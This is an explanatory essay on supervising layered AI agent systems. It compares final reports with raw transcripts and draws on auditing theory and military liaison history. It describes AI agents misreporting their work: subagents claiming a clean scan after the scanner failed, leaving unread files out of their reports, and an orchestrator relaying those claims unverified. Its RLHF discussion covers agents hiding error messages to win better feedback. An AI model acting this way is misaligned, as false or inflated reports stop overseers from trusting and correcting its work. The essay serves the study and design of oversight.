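# Direct observation and summarized reports in the supervision of layered AI systems

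## How layered AI systems work and what the overseer sees

In a layered AI system, one AI agent hands parts of a task to other agents and combines what they return. Software developers use such systems to write and review code, and researchers use them to search the web and read documents. A person types a goal and, minutes or hours later, reads a final report in which an agent describes what it did and what it found. The system also stores a record of the run, including the files the agents opened and the commands they ran.

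The overseer is the person responsible for the system's work, who can accept it, correct it or stop it. When the final report arrives and the work looks finished, the overseer has to decide whether to accept the report as it stands or check the record of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so the report often becomes the main account of the work. More than a third of the 435 real reports in the paper's sample contained at least one false or unsupported claim. But the record is long, and reading it uses up the time that delegation should have saved.

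### One run from start to finish

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, acts with the tools available, observes the result and repeats. Part of that software, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model. The harness can also record the agent's actions, since they pass through it.

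In an invented run, a developer about to release a website that sells concert tickets asks a layered system to review the code for security problems. The repository, the folder that holds the project's code, contains 60 files. Her request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides the work and reports to the person. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, Microsoft's Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs one agent for web pages, one for files and one for writing code. So far in the ticket run, the harness has stored the developer's request and the orchestrator's listing of the files, and no information has been lost.

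The orchestrator splits the files into groups of 20 and starts three subagents, which each do part of the task and report back to it. One gets the code for accounts and logins, another gets payments, and the third gets everything else and also checks the outside libraries the site depends on. Information can get lost at this step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, and Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* states that the text of the instruction is the only content passed down from the agent above. For example, the developer may have mentioned in her request that refunds had been behaving oddly. If the orchestrator leaves this remark out of its instruction, the payments subagent never receives it, though the remark is still in the orchestrator's stored record.

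The accounts subagent then opens all 20 of its files and finds that the links for resetting a password never expire. The payments subagent opens 14 and stops, leaving six files about refunds unread. The libraries subagent opens all 20 of its files and starts a scanner, a program that compares the site's libraries with a public list of known flaws. The scanner cannot reach the internet and quits with an error. The harness writes all of this into the raw transcript, the full stored record of a run's messages, tool calls (the model's requests to open a file or run a command), tool results and any visible reasoning text. The orchestrator has not yet received any of it.

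Each subagent finishes by sending the orchestrator one paragraph, and the orchestrator receives nothing else. The accounts subagent describes the reset links and gives the file and line. The payments subagent writes that it reviewed the payments code, including card storage and checkout, and found no serious problems. The libraries subagent writes that its files look sound and that the library scan came back clean. The text of the 54 files, the scanner's error and any trace of the six unopened files remain in the subagents' transcripts.

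Anthropic designed Claude Code to drop this detail. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. Claude Code does report a few facts about a subagent's run. For instance, it marks the output as partial when a subagent reaches its turn limit. The payments subagent stopped well short of any limit, so its paragraph would not be marked.

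Finally the orchestrator writes a one-page report stating that the system reviewed all 60 files, that the library scan was clean, and that the review found one problem, the reset links. Only one of these three statements is right, and the page omits the line number. An orchestrator may summarize what its subagents returned, and Anthropic advises developers who want the original wording to ask for it explicitly. The developer has only the page in front of her, but she can still check the subagents' transcripts, which stay in separate files until a clean-up period ends.

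Real runs can have more layers than this. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main agent, so a finding from the lowest layer may pass through three other agents before a person reads it.

### Four levels of detail

The developer can look at the run at four levels of detail, and the failed scan appears differently at each.

| Level | What it is | What she would find about the scan |
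|---|---|---|
| Final report | The closing message of the agent | A statement that the scan was clean |
| Third-party summary | An account by a model or program that did not do the work | The failure, if the summarizing model picked it out |
| Structured view | A display that fixed rules compute from the transcript | The scanner, in a list of commands that failed |
| Raw transcript | The full stored record | The command, the error message and what the subagent wrote next |

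Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS, a tool that produces a third-party summary of a run. It arranges the run in layers, from the overall plan down through the agents' actions to the logs of single operations. All eight developers they interviewed had found raw logs hard to understand. One of them often had to work out by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the log had no entry for that. A summarizing model has no unfinished work of its own to gloss over, but it can still misread the record or leave out an important line.

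A structured view involves no such judgment, and the same transcript always gives the same list. Its weak point is the rule that produces the list. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how coding agents use technical documents, draws on transcripts in four incompatible formats. One family of agents edited files through shell commands, with the file names inside the command text. Without a rule for reading those commands, the program would have counted zero documentation events for the entire family, and a reader could not have distinguished that count from a true zero.

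The rules also determine what counts as reading a file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on file-review tasks and counted a file as touched once the agent had received a single line unique to that file. This threshold is sensible if the aim is to avoid accusing an agent unfairly, but an overseer who sees "100% of files touched" can't conclude that the agent received more than one line of each.

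The raw transcript contains both a log of what the agents executed and the agents' own narration. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the two across 5,851 recorded coding sessions, with roughly 356,000 tool calls in the log and some 54,000 turns of replies and thinking text in the narration. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts records into those the running software emits, those a person or model infers afterwards, and those the agent declares about itself. It rates the agent's declarations as the weakest and includes among them links that rest on the agent's stated reasoning, because a reasoning trace is text the model wrote, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. So if the developer reads "I have now checked the refund files" in the payments subagent's transcript, she is reading a self-report, and the evidence for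 or against it is whether the transcript contains a call that opened the files.

Some of the narration is itself a summary. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text that Anthropic's models return to developers is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. By default, most current Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers request the summary. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning, and developers cannot read the reasoning items they carry from one call to the next. An overseer with a "full" transcript may therefore have a complete log of actions but only another model's summary of the thinking, or no record of the thinking at all.

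The log of actions also has limits. Yang and colleagues compared 395 disputed claims with the agents' records and could not resolve 56 of them because the records did not show what state the work was in. Wang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of systems that record agent runs and found none that reported protection against later tampering. Without such protection, an overseer has to trust whoever holds the transcript.

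Direct observation therefore includes checking the work itself as well as reading the raw transcript, without relying on the agent's account. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrongly asserted that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Each database instruction began with a comment, which caused the new routine to discard it.

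The developer with the ticket site could rerun the library scan herself in a few minutes. She could also make a spot check, which means directly observing part of the work, chosen at random or by a rule. For example, she might open one of the three subagents' transcripts at random, or every transcript in which a command failed.

### Three ways a report can mislead

The payments subagent's paragraph is accurate but misleads by omission, because a reader will assume that "the payments code" includes refunds. Smyth and colleagues found a close parallel in a release check by GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, which reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. The report's wording does not reveal this gap, so the overseer needs a list of the files opened to compare with the report.

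The libraries subagent wrongly told the orchestrator that the library scan was clean, and the orchestrator repeated the claim. Anthropic acknowledges this behavior in the system card (the published safety and capability documentation) for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote as saying that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Reading the orchestrator's transcript would not help the developer here, because nothing in it conflicts with the report. She has to read the transcript of the libraries subagent, which made the claim first.

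When the libraries subagent wrote that the scan came back clean, it had the scanner's error message in its own record. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. In a security audit, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, told the user that it had read the full source of a service with 100 files. Smyth and colleagues checked the tool calls and found that it had touched 41. They had planted four defects in the code, and the agent reported none of them.

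The claim that the system reviewed all 60 files is harder to classify. No subagent made it. The orchestrator took three subagent paragraphs that mentioned no problems as proof of three complete reviews, and so turned an omission into a false claim. The claim is an unsupported inference when judged against the orchestrator's own transcript. Smyth and colleagues pool the subagents' file reads with the main agent's before they judge a report, and it would count as an overclaim by that method. Pooling seems better for an overseer, who is responsible for the whole system and gains little from learning which layer introduced the mistake.

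A report on incomplete work is misleading only if it overclaims or does not disclose the gap. If the payments subagent had added that it did not open the six refund files, the developer would have known exactly where to look.

These errors can occur without any intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's words with the record and draw no inference about motive, and Yang and colleagues caution that a claim can go beyond the evidence without being false. The payments subagent stopped early and wrote a short paragraph, and the orchestrator condensed what it received. Whatever the cause, the developer is about to release refund code that no person or agent has reviewed.

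### The same choice in human organizations

Armies, companies and hospitals have long had to choose between direct observation and summarized reports, because their leaders also work from accounts that other people have shortened on the way up. A commander may send trusted officers to look at a chosen part of the force outside the normal reports (the "directed telescope"), and a manager may talk to employees two or more levels below (skip-level contact). Theory can work out when a check is worth the resources it takes. Military histories can show in detail who knew what and when, but they cannot be used to estimate how often reports fail, because historians pick memorable campaigns. Surveys and comparisons of reports with records give a better idea of how often this happens, and field experiments that assign visits or audits at random can isolate the effect of checking. With AI agents, researchers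 can run the same task dozens of times and compare every report with a stored record, which is impossible with an army, but the researchers choose the tasks. Records of deployed systems come from real work but overrepresent failures that somebody noticed. Tests of how well people and models read transcripts help show whether direct observation is useful at all. Evidence from human organizations needs the most care when applied to AI, because people on a ward or in a battalion can tidy up for a visit and may resent it, whereas opening the transcript of a finished run cannot change what the agent did.

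## Theory: what reports lose, when checking pays, and when watching does harm

If the developer with the ticket site could instantly read and understand every transcript, she would have no reason to rely on the final report. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that a summary computed from a record can never be more useful than the record itself, as long as reading takes no time or effort. Any argument for summaries therefore has to depend on the time and effort of reading, or on how checking changes behavior. Economists have modeled both, and some of their models imply that an overseer can do better by knowing less.

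### Why a summary cannot beat the record

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Blackwell's theorem, which compares two sources of information about an unknown fact, such as whether the refund code has a flaw. The second source is a "garbling" of the first if a fixed procedure, possibly with some randomness, can turn the first into the second. Blackwell showed that in that case everyone who reasons by the rules of probability does at least as well with the first source, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose. Conversely, if everyone does at least as well with the first source, the second must be a garbling of it.

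In symbols, let Pᵢ(x) be the probability of record x when the true state is i, and let K(x, y) be the probability that the summarizer turns record x into summary y. The probability of summary y in state i is then

Qᵢ(y) = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) K(x, y).

K does not depend on i, because the summarizer learns about the truth only from the record. This gives one half of the proof, since a reader with the record can run the summarizer herself and act on the summary, and so can always match its results. For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric result, the separating hyperplane theorem, to show that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, the second is better for some decision.

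Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. A list of failed commands would have led the ticket developer to the broken scanner, and a list of opened files would have led her to the six unread refund files. Neither list can be computed from the other, so the better one depends on what she needs to decide. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) applies the same reasoning to monitoring: an operator can degrade a rich log into a poorer one, but the poorer log may not support every policy that the rich one does. This is a reason to store the full transcript even if nobody plans to read it.

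A summary can keep everything in the data that bears on a question, and statisticians call such a summary sufficient. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats sufficiency as the special case of Blackwell's comparison in which the summarizing procedure has no randomness. A correct list of failed commands is sufficient if the developer only wants to know whether any command failed, but not if the developer is deciding whether to release the site.

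Blackwell's theorem also assumes a reader who, without effort, notices every line and knows what each error code implies. A real developer might skim past the scanner's error in a log of 2,000 lines, while a model that summarizes the log might put that error first in its summary. The theorem also takes the record as given, so it doesn't address whether an agent would have acted differently if it had known that somebody would read the record.

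### What several layers of reports lose

The economist Anthony Downs argued that officials distort the information they pass up to their superiors and the orders they pass down. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), he proposed that these distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of canceling out, so people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a very inaccurate and overly optimistic picture. The paper lists hypotheses without measurements, condensing the book-length theory that became *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967).

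Oliver Williamson expressed the idea as a formula in a 1967 article, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If a chain has *n* levels and the fraction is the same at each step, the fraction that survives the whole chain is *a* to the power *n* − 1. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one experiment, a sketch of an owl became recognizably a cat after eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's version.

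The same arithmetic applies to reports going up. If each layer passes on 80% of what matters, three layers leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 80% is only an illustration, but experiments on chains of language models have produced measured figures.

This calculation assumes that a finding that survived the first layer is no more or less likely than any other to survive the second. Suppose there are 100 important findings and each layer, given all of them, would drop 20. Then 80 findings reach the top if all three layers would drop the same 20, but only 40 do if each would drop a different 20. Layers built on the same model probably omit some of the same kinds of findings, such as those that look routine, which would push the result toward 80. More findings would then reach the overseer, but the same kind would go missing on every run.

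The assumption also fails when a layer can check more than the message it received. In a model by the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, effective monitoring can reduce errors as reports move up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They are right about a layer that has only the copy, but an orchestrator that reruns the library scan or opens the subagent's transcript has gone back to the original and can repair the error. Downs similarly argued that leaders of offices need duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to find out how much the official channel distorts information.

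Removing layers is another remedy, although it gives each remaining layer more to read. In an organization with 100 workers, a worker's report passes through two managers if each manager handles ten people, and three if each handles five. If every manager passes on 80% of the information they receive, the flatter organization keeps 64% and the taller one 51%. But if managers who handle ten people pass on less than about 72%, while those who handle five still pass on 80%, the flatter organization loses more.

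Downs's officials shade the truth partly because they want promotion. Game theorists study such shading with models of cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) analyzed a message that passes through a chain of intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the final decision. They first considered equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In these equilibria, intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference, so an honest orchestrator above a biased subagent is no better than a biased orchestrator above an honest subagent. More bias in any intermediary can only shrink the set of possible outcomes. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) states this last result formally.

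None of these results carries over to equilibria in which the parties randomize. In those equilibria, an intermediary can sometimes help, because random blurring can leave the original sender with less to gain from exaggerating. A language model's wording varies from run to run, but there is no particular reason to expect the precisely balanced randomizing that such an equilibrium needs. A more basic mismatch between the theory and AI supervision is that an overseer with a stored transcript *can* check the message.

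### Which reports to check

Checking every report would use up the time that delegation saved. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports are worth auditing. In one reading of his model, an investor puts money into a firm whose income varies at random. Only the firm sees the income, unless somebody pays for an audit. The investor and the firm agree beforehand when an audit will happen and how much the firm will pay in each case.

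The firm must owe the same fixed amount for every unaudited income, because otherwise it would always report whichever one let it pay least. The firm must also be willing to ask for an audit when the contract calls for one, so an audited firm's payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed amount. Townsend proved that, under his assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires audits only for incomes below some cutoff.

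The result closely resembles an ordinary loan. A firm that owes 40 and earns 70 pays the 40 without an audit. If it earns only 30, it declares bankruptcy, an audit costing 5 confirms the figure, and the investor gets up to 25. The contract requires an audit only when the firm says it can't pay in full, because only then could it pay less by understating its earnings.

So an overseer should check the reports that favor the reporter. For an AI agent this usually reverses the direction of the audit, because the favorable report is a claim of success. A user who believes the claim will accept the work, and a grader who believes it during training will give a higher score. The libraries subagent had little to gain by inventing a scanner failure, whereas a clean scan closed the task. But an agent might avoid the rest of a hard task by calling it impossible, and then the overseer should check the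 claim of failure.

Most final reports claim some kind of success, so under this rule alone the overseer could end up reading nearly every transcript. She can narrow the rule to claims that let the agent stop, such as "all 60 files reviewed". She can also check at random. Townsend showed that random auditing can leave both sides better off than a fixed cutoff, and called this a major criticism of his own fixed scheme. His model also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but an agent's record may not settle whether a claim is true.

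### How often to check, and whether the agent will notice

A small inspection game gives a rate for random checks. Let an honest report earn the agent 0, an undetected misreport earn it *g*, and a detected one cost it *P*. If the overseer inspects a fraction *q* of reports and an inspection always finds a misreport, the agent expects

(1 − q)g − qP

from misreporting. This equals zero when q = g/(g + P). With g = 1 and P = 4, the agent is indifferent at 20%, and any higher rate makes honesty the better choice. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers the figure to 10%.

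Real inspections miss some misreports. If an inspection catches only half of the misreports it examines, the overseer has to inspect 40% of reports to get the same deterrent effect. If it catches fewer than 20%, then with these payoffs misreporting would still be worthwhile even if she read every transcript. The quality of inspection therefore limits deterrence, however often she inspects.

Once the agent is honest, checking its reports wastes the overseer's time, so she stops, and the agent can again gain by misreporting. Without a binding rule, the game settles where she is indifferent between checking and not checking, and the agent is indifferent between honesty and misreporting. She inspects 20% of reports, and the agent misreports just often enough to justify her effort. A larger penalty for misreporting then makes her inspect less often but doesn't change how often the agent misreports.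 If she can commit to inspecting a fixed 21%, the agent does best never to misreport. She can have a script select transcripts at a fixed rate, which makes commitment easier for her than for most human managers.

The agent must also be unable to tell which report the supervisor will check. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, loss of control across levels need not limit the size of a firm. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute this and cite a later mathematical refutation. Even if that refutation is right, an agent in the inspection game can safely misreport in transcripts it knows nobody will open.

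All of this assumes that the agent responds to *g* and *P*, but it is not obvious what these are for an AI agent. The payments subagent has no wage to lose, and on its next run it will not remember being caught. Inspection can deter a model in two ways. The developer can use the results in training, so that misreporting lowers the model's score and becomes less common in later versions. Or the model can learn about the inspections from the context of the run and may behave differently as a result, though experiments are needed to show whether it does. A user's private reading of one transcript in five has no deterrent effect if the results are not used in training and the model is not told about the inspections.

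An overseer whose model doesn't respond to the threat of checks can still detect misleading reports. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports are misleading and that reading a transcript always exposes the problem. If she reads 20 at random, she catches 2 of the 10 on average and accepts the other 8. With a fully responsive agent, the same 20 readings would have prevented all 10. A checking rate copied from the inspection game could therefore badly mislead her, because she would be counting on deterrence and getting only detection. But detection doesn't depend on the agent's motives. If she opens the payments transcript before the release, she finds the six unread refund files, whether the agent left them out deliberately or summarized its work badly.

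### Training on what a person can see

Training can teach a model to respond to checks, and also to look good to people who see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

In their main example, an AI agent is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The human evaluator sees only a log. The agent can hide a command's error messages from the log by adding a short piece of code to the command. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed, and hid the error.

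An example with invented values shows how feedback can reward an agent for hiding errors. A skipped installation is worth 0, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −4, since hiding the error makes things worse. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will value that log at 0.1 × (−4), or −0.4. This is higher than the −3 for a visible failure, so the agent gets better feedback by hiding its errors. Hiding stops being the better choice only when the evaluator's suspicion passes 75%. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched away from hiding exactly where their theory predicted.

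Deceptive inflation occurs when a trained agent, compared with a reference agent, increases the average amount by which people overestimate its work and also makes its work look better to them overall. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent reduces people's underestimates of its work at the expense of the real task. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan the next steps. An agent that pads its logs to reassure a suspicious reader does much the same.

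Their central theorem guarantees that at least one of the two failures will occur, under these conditions:

- Each state of the world always produces the same observation, although different states may look alike.
- The evaluator forms some belief about what happened from what she saw. She then tends to choose the run that looks better under that belief, with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference.
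- The training method wrongly treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It has unlimited comparisons and finds the best possible behavior by that standard.
- The comparison is between behavior that is best by this standard but not truly best, and behavior that is truly best but not best by this standard.

The last condition matters because partial observation does no damage when the same behavior both looks good to the evaluator and achieves good results. The gap would also close if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

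The theorem doesn't cover the final report, because its model assumes that what people observe depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent tells them. The paper explicitly excludes the case of an agent that assures its user that things are going well. The problem is probably at least as bad there, since writing "the scan came back clean" takes less ingenuity than hiding an error message, but this is an extrapolation that needs experiments to support it.

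Better training methods help up to a point. Lang and colleagues tested a method that is given what the evaluator could see and what she would conclude from it. It found the best behavior in three of four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in the fourth, a version of the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding code, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the evaluator would value the two cases separately. They also mention, among other remedies, mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation. In a layered system, that would mean having some graders read transcripts during training.

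### When it is better not to look

In the models discussed so far, looking at more of the work takes resources but does no harm in itself. Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that additional information about a worker never hurts an employer who can write a contract that depends on what she observes. In several later models without that assumption about contracts, additional information can hurt her.

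Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes observing what an expert does from observing the results. His expert wants to appear competent and can't be paid based on results. His main example can be told as a story about an analyst who must say "buy" or "hold" about a company that is equally likely to rise or fall. "Buy" is correct if the company will rise, and "hold" is correct if it will fall. Half of analysts are good. A good analyst always recognizes a company that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall, while a bad analyst guesses every time.

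If the employer sees only whether the call was right, the analyst does best to follow his own information. He is then right with probability 3/4 when the company rises and 1/2 when it falls, or 5/8 overall. But if the employer also sees the call itself, "buy" makes him look better. When the company rises, an analyst who said "buy" is good with probability 2/3, and one who said "hold" is certainly bad. When it falls, the employer learns nothing about him from the call. So every analyst says "buy" regardless of what he knows. The employer's success rate drops to 1/2, and she no longer learns anything about who is good.

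The harm depends on how much better the expert is at recognizing one kind of case than another. When Prat changed the example so that good analysts could also recognize falling companies, the problem disappeared once they did so at least 75% of the time. Above that level, watching the call leaves the analyst's behavior unchanged and gives the employer a better idea of his ability. Below it, the employer should commit in advance not to look, even though looking would be useful once the analyst has made the call. Prat also found that observing results makes it safer to observe actions, because the fear of a visible failure discourages bluffing. Fox and Van Weelden add in *Costly transparency* that even watching results can do harm if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because the expert may choose whatever is most likely to be correct when the employer would have preferred the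 safer option.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, argues that watching can do harm by making an employer's threats less credible. Suppose an owner warns a contractor that she will replace him if he finishes late. If she can easily find out why he was late, she may learn that he is a good builder who had bad luck, and it will then be in her interest to keep him. He can foresee this, so he works less hard. An owner who knows only that the work was late can carry out her threat more easily. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, found a related effect, that reducing the flow of information gives an agent stronger incentives to reveal what he privately knows.

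*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a boss's oversight affects a subordinate's initiative. The subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and the boss can overrule him if she has found out enough herself. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the choice. Let *E* be the probability that the boss becomes informed, and *b* the subordinate's private benefit from getting his favorite project. His effort benefits him only when she is uninformed, so he works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*. If that marginal cost rises in proportion to effort, a boss who cuts *E* from 80% to 40% triples the subordinate's effort, but she also approves some projects that she would have rejected if informed. Formal authority also affects what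 the subordinate tells her at the outset. If she has it and his aims differ a lot from hers, he may withhold what he knows for fear that she will use it to overrule him. If he has it, he gains from keeping her informed.

Aghion and Tirole limit this result to cases where nobody knows in advance which project is best. In models of monitoring, both sides already know what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking will "unambiguously induce the agent to behave better". These models also fit an agent that claims to have read files it never opened, since both sides already know that this is wrong.

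### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Watching does this kind of harm only if the agent expects to be watched and cares about the verdict. Neither condition holds when a user opens the transcript of a finished run, since the agent has already acted and will learn nothing from her reading it. In this ordinary case, the arguments of Prat, Crémer, and Aghion and Tirole give her no reason to avoid the transcript, and her only reason to skip it is the time it takes to read.

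Training is different, because a model whose transcripts are graded will tend toward whatever earns a good score. It then resembles Prat's analyst, even if the model has no wish to impress anybody. If graders assume that a capable security reviewer always finds something, they could end up with a model that reports flaws in sound code, just as the analyst always said "buy". Prat's result about combining the two kinds of observation suggests that graders who score the transcript should also score the outcome, for example by planting known defects and counting how many the agent finds. A user's private reading can also become part of this process if she rates the run and the developer trains on her ratings.

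Crémer's argument applies less strongly to AI because it requires a threat that the overseer would later prefer to withdraw, and she can avoid that temptation by handing the decision to a program. The program can reject every report whose list of opened files is incomplete, whatever the excuse, whereas a person who opens the transcript might accept a plausible one, particularly if she treats the agent's narration as evidence of what it did.

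It is harder to judge whether a model loses initiative under supervision. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works less because he weighs his effort against the chance that his boss will overrule him, and a model need not make that calculation in a single run. But if an overseer keeps interrupting a run to reverse an agent's design choices, the agent might still stop proposing any, because her corrections become part of the text it responds to. This loss of initiative would come from her interventions, and she can read the transcript without intervening.

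The other half of their model, about the boss, applies to AI systems with little change. She investigates more when the stakes are higher and when she has less reason to think the subordinate shares her goals. When she has too many activities to follow, she approves proposals without checking them, and real authority passes to the subordinate. A developer who receives forty final reports a day and opens none of the transcripts still has the formal right to reject any report, but the orchestrator effectively decides what gets released.

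## Military case histories: liaison officers and the directed telescope

A general with 100,000 soldiers can't watch them all, just as the developer with forty final reports a day can't read every transcript. Many commanders have therefore relied on a few trusted officers who told them in person what they had seen. The historian Martin van Creveld called these officers the directed telescope in *Command in war* and in an earlier report for the US Department of Defense. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Israeli army of 1973.

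### Why Napoleon sent Lebrun

Napoleon had a large staff and relied heavily on its routine reports, but according to Griffin, they often lacked detail and he could not trust their accounts of leadership and morale. His distrust made sense, because a commander who describes his own troops' morale is partly assessing his own leadership. Napoleon kept the reports and added a second channel, made up of senior aides with the rank of general and a group of six to thirteen junior officers, who could go around the chain of command to any unit he wanted to know about.

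Napoleon ordered one of these aides, Lebrun, to visit a subordinate's corps and describe its commander and the state of its infantry, artillery, supply trains, magazines and hospitals. Lebrun was also to pass on "the rumors circulating in and around the corps". The commander had presumably already reported on his guns and hospitals, so Napoleon could compare the two accounts item by item. No official report would have contained the rumors, so Lebrun was the only source for them. An overseer who reads an agent's transcript can likewise check the claims in the final report, and may also find something the report never mentions, such as a strange error that the agent worked around.

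In a passage that the U.S. Marine Corps quotes in its doctrine on command and control, van Creveld argued that an organization with too little information for its task must either process more information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. The directed telescope is a modest version of the first option, because it adds information about one place at a time.

At first, Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander in the American Civil War, gave simple orders, trusted his generals to carry them out and saw no need to verify their reports. After the Seven Days' Battles of 1862, he realized that he had no way of knowing how his divisions were operating during a battle. In March 1863 he asked the Confederate president for a corps of trained officers who would, among other duties, see that units obeyed orders. Lee had reduced what he needed to know in order to command by leaving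 more decisions to his generals, but he still needed to know whether they had done what he asked.

Direct observation can also replace some reports. The Union general William Sherman required only one regular report from his subordinate commands on campaign, a count of their strength, and used his aides to find out the rest. In the Second World War, George Patton sent members of his Third Army staff to front-line units every day, and his army required fewer reports than any other field army in Europe. Both generals could require fewer reports because they sent people to look more often. An overseer who distrusts an agent's short final reports can also observe more often, since a longer report from the same agent would still be a self-report.

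### What an observer needs to know beforehand

Before one of the battles of 1864, the Union commander Ulysses Grant told his aides to discuss his orders with him freely and to learn his views on every contingency. He planned to send them to the critical points of the line to keep him informed. If an emergency left no time to consult him, they were to explain his views to the commanders on the spot and urge them to act. Grant had four of these aides on a staff of fourteen, and he dined with them every night.

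An aide without this briefing could have reported that a division had halted, but not whether the halt mattered. Anyone who reads a transcript for the ticket developer has the same problem. Suppose she asks a second model to summarize the payments subagent's run and forgets to mention that refunds have been behaving oddly. The model sees that the subagent read 14 files and wrote a sensible paragraph, and it may leave the six unread files out of its summary. If she mentions the refunds, the model has a reason to put those files first.

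Dinner with Grant probably made his aides frank, but it may also have made them slow to notice evidence against a plan they had spent the evening discussing. Griffin does not consider this risk, which is a reason to tell a reviewer what the overseer wants to achieve but not how well she thinks the run went.

### The Somme and the German questionnaire

By 1916 the British headquarters in France stood well behind the front, connected to it by telegraph and telephone. British liaison officers mostly relayed messages or represented their own commanders at headquarters. In Griffin's account, the only tactical news came from division headquarters, which were too far from their units to know what the fighting was like. The British suffered almost 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Battle of the Somme, and the high command took days to grasp the scale of the loss.

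He probably overstates the case when he argues that the lack of a directed telescope contributed directly to the disaster. Much of the loss came in the first hours, before an observer could have seen it and reported back to a general who could stop the attack. Observers could have done more in the week before, by checking whether the British shelling had cut the German barbed wire, which in many places it had not. On this reading, the British most needed someone to check, before they attacked, the claim that the attack depended on.

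German staff officers from higher headquarters visited the front line every week. Each had a fixed section of the front and a questionnaire about morale, supply, fortifications and general conditions. Because they asked every unit the same questions, headquarters could compare sections with each other and from week to week. During a battle the officers returned to their own sections as a backup to the telephone, so they already knew what those sections normally looked like. Front-line commanders gradually stopped treating them as outsiders and told them more. Familiarity may also have made some officers lenient, which an army could have guarded against by swapping a few sections each month.

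George Marshall, then chief of operations of the US First Army, sent captains and lieutenants forward with the attacking divisions and gave each of them six carrier pigeons to release at set hours. Each bird brought back the position of the front line and a brief description of the fighting. Because the schedule was fixed, headquarters also heard from officers who had nothing exciting to report. If observers write only when they see something remarkable, a commander can't tell whether a silent observer is in a quiet sector or has been killed.

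### Listening to their own radios

In the Second World War, units often moved too fast for telephone lines to keep up. In 1939 the British Army formed the General Headquarters Liaison Regiment, known as Phantom. Its small patrols worked at a division's headquarters or with one of its forward units and radioed what they learned to the headquarters of the whole army, several levels up. The ordinary channel had failed because of overwork, not bias or ambition. Staff officers at the front had orders to keep their superiors informed, but Griffin found that their other duties overwhelmed them.

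Phantom's officers had to send facts without their own conclusions and name their source in every message. One message from an American unit in August 1944 cited a major on a division's operations staff. It stated that forward positions had not changed up to 6:30 that morning and gave the map coordinates where one formation had gathered. The reader at army headquarters could weigh the claim by its source and ask the major questions. A good third-party summary of an agent's run could follow both rules, with each statement tied to the tool call or message that supports it.

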